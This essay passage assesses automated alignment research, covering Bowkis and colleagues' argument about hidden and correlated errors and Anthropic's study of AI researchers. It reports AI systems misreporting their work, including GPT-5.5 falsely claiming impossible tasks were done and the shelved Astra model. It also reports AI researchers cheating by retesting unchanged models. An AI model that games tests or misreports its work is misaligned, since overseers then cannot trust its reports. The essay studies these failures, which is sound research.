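The argument starts from the fact that nobody can safely measure whether a very capable model would misbehave when it mattered. Researchers have to measure something else, such as the model's honesty in tests, and judge what the result means. People make systematic errors in such judgements. If they train AI systems by rewarding research that looks right to them, the remaining errors will tend to be ones they don't notice.

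AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues add that today's models already misreport their work on hard tasks. When given impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed 29% of the time that it had finished them.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment a developer might discover them only after releasing a dangerous system. Hubinger, who considers automation a very good plan, gives related reasons for people to keep working on the hard problems. People may have to solve some of these problems just to make the AI researcher trustworthy, and they can't judge its work on problems they have never studied.

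Even correct studies can mislead people when combined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing some goal of its own. Suppose each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is honest as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, together they favour honesty by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 to 1. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten share a false assumption, and that in this case a scheming model would produce the same results as an honest one. The ratio becomes

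$$\frac{1}{0.2+0.8/2^{10}}\approx 5$$

Someone who started with even odds should now put the chance that the model is scheming at 17%, not the 0.1% they would get by treating the papers as independent. Another hundred papers with the same assumption would make almost no difference, because the ratio can never exceed 5. Using AIs as researchers makes this problem worse if they are copies of one model, because they share its blind spots.

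This is a claim about a gap, and no step in the argument depends on having a rival method. Bowkis and colleagues don't claim that automated research must fail, and they end with a list of problems for researchers to solve. They do claim that errors in automated research will be harder to find than errors in human research, but this compares it with a method that already exists.

### Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers

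*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August, is the most direct test so far of whether AI systems can do useful alignment research. It covers ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and power seeking. For each one, five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix the failure in a small open model.

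The AI researchers read earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before they saw any results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. For each benchmark it calculated

$$\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{old score}}$$

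so a model that went from 60% to 80% had closed half of the gap. It combined these fractions by multiplying them and taking the appropriate root, which gives zero if a method fails to improve even one benchmark. The AI researchers could see one another's scores and kept going for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues took several precautions against misleadingly high scores. They never showed the AI researchers any test questions, and they kept one benchmark for each failure completely secret. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always helped in audits where another AI model tried to provoke the failure over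 several turns.

They also paid 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the AI score was the best of about 150. If 150 equally good methods each received a score with a typical random error of three points, the top-scoring one would look about eight points better than it was.

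In another experiment, a weaker model helped align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet had been trying to raise the model's score on that same kind of audit, so this is weaker evidence than the results on the secret benchmarks in the main experiment.

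The study is strong evidence against the claim that AI systems can't do useful alignment research. It is also some evidence that methods developed on weak models can work on stronger ones. But it provides little evidence about the sharp left turn, because the larger models were still harmless, and the team retrained them and could check the results. When the AI researchers worked towards only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others, so success on one test can be misleading even among weak models.

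It also does not answer Bowkis and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that people already know how to measure. They say their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers train their most capable models. They worry that alignment research will fall behind, since failures that appear only over days of work take much longer to test than new capabilities.

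Some of their findings support the concern about shared blind spots. Of the methods the AI researchers proposed for sycophancy, 98% relied on the same basic technique, and 95% of those for power seeking belonged to one family. The team reported cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, an AI researcher had only retested an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. But the AI researchers were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, and the same model approved their code and confirmed the suspected cheating. The reported rate of 2.4% therefore includes only cheating that one copy recognised in another, and the true rate may be higher.

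A model that misreports what it has done would be a dangerous alignment researcher, because people would rely on its reports. OpenAI noticed this fault in Astra, the model it shelved, during tests of ordinary work, where it could check what the model had done. Leike expects that developers can improve their safeguards gradually as AI takes over more research. Astra shows that a new model can be worse than the last one at reporting its work accurately, the ability that matters most for this plan.

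### When a better plan would change the answer

If someone proposed a better way to do alignment research, Chen and colleagues' results would still hold, and the gap that Bowkis and colleagues describe would remain. But a better plan would matter to a developer deciding what to do over the next year. Human research is the obvious substitute, though it is slow and human researchers also share errors. If companies keep building more capable systems, humans working alone may not finish in time, so using AI systems as researchers could be sensible despite their faults. During a long halt in development, people could rely on those systems much less.

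Barak thinks AI can help with alignment research but will not be a "magic bullet", because the work still needs many rounds of experiments. Meanwhile, developers will keep using AI systems for more important work, including developing new AI. This is a reason not to treat automated alignment research as a substitute for caution. He also doubts that a pause is feasible or that governments would use one well. One can agree with him about automation but not about a pause, since whether AI will solve alignment quickly is a separate question from whether governments can agree to pause.

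Developers can also find out how serious the problem of unnoticed errors is without choosing between plans. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest having non-experts use AI to repeat finished projects whose results are too recent for the AI to have seen in training. If the second team misses most of the hidden errors, developers should not rely on AI researchers to certify a dangerous model, even if nobody has a better way to do the research.
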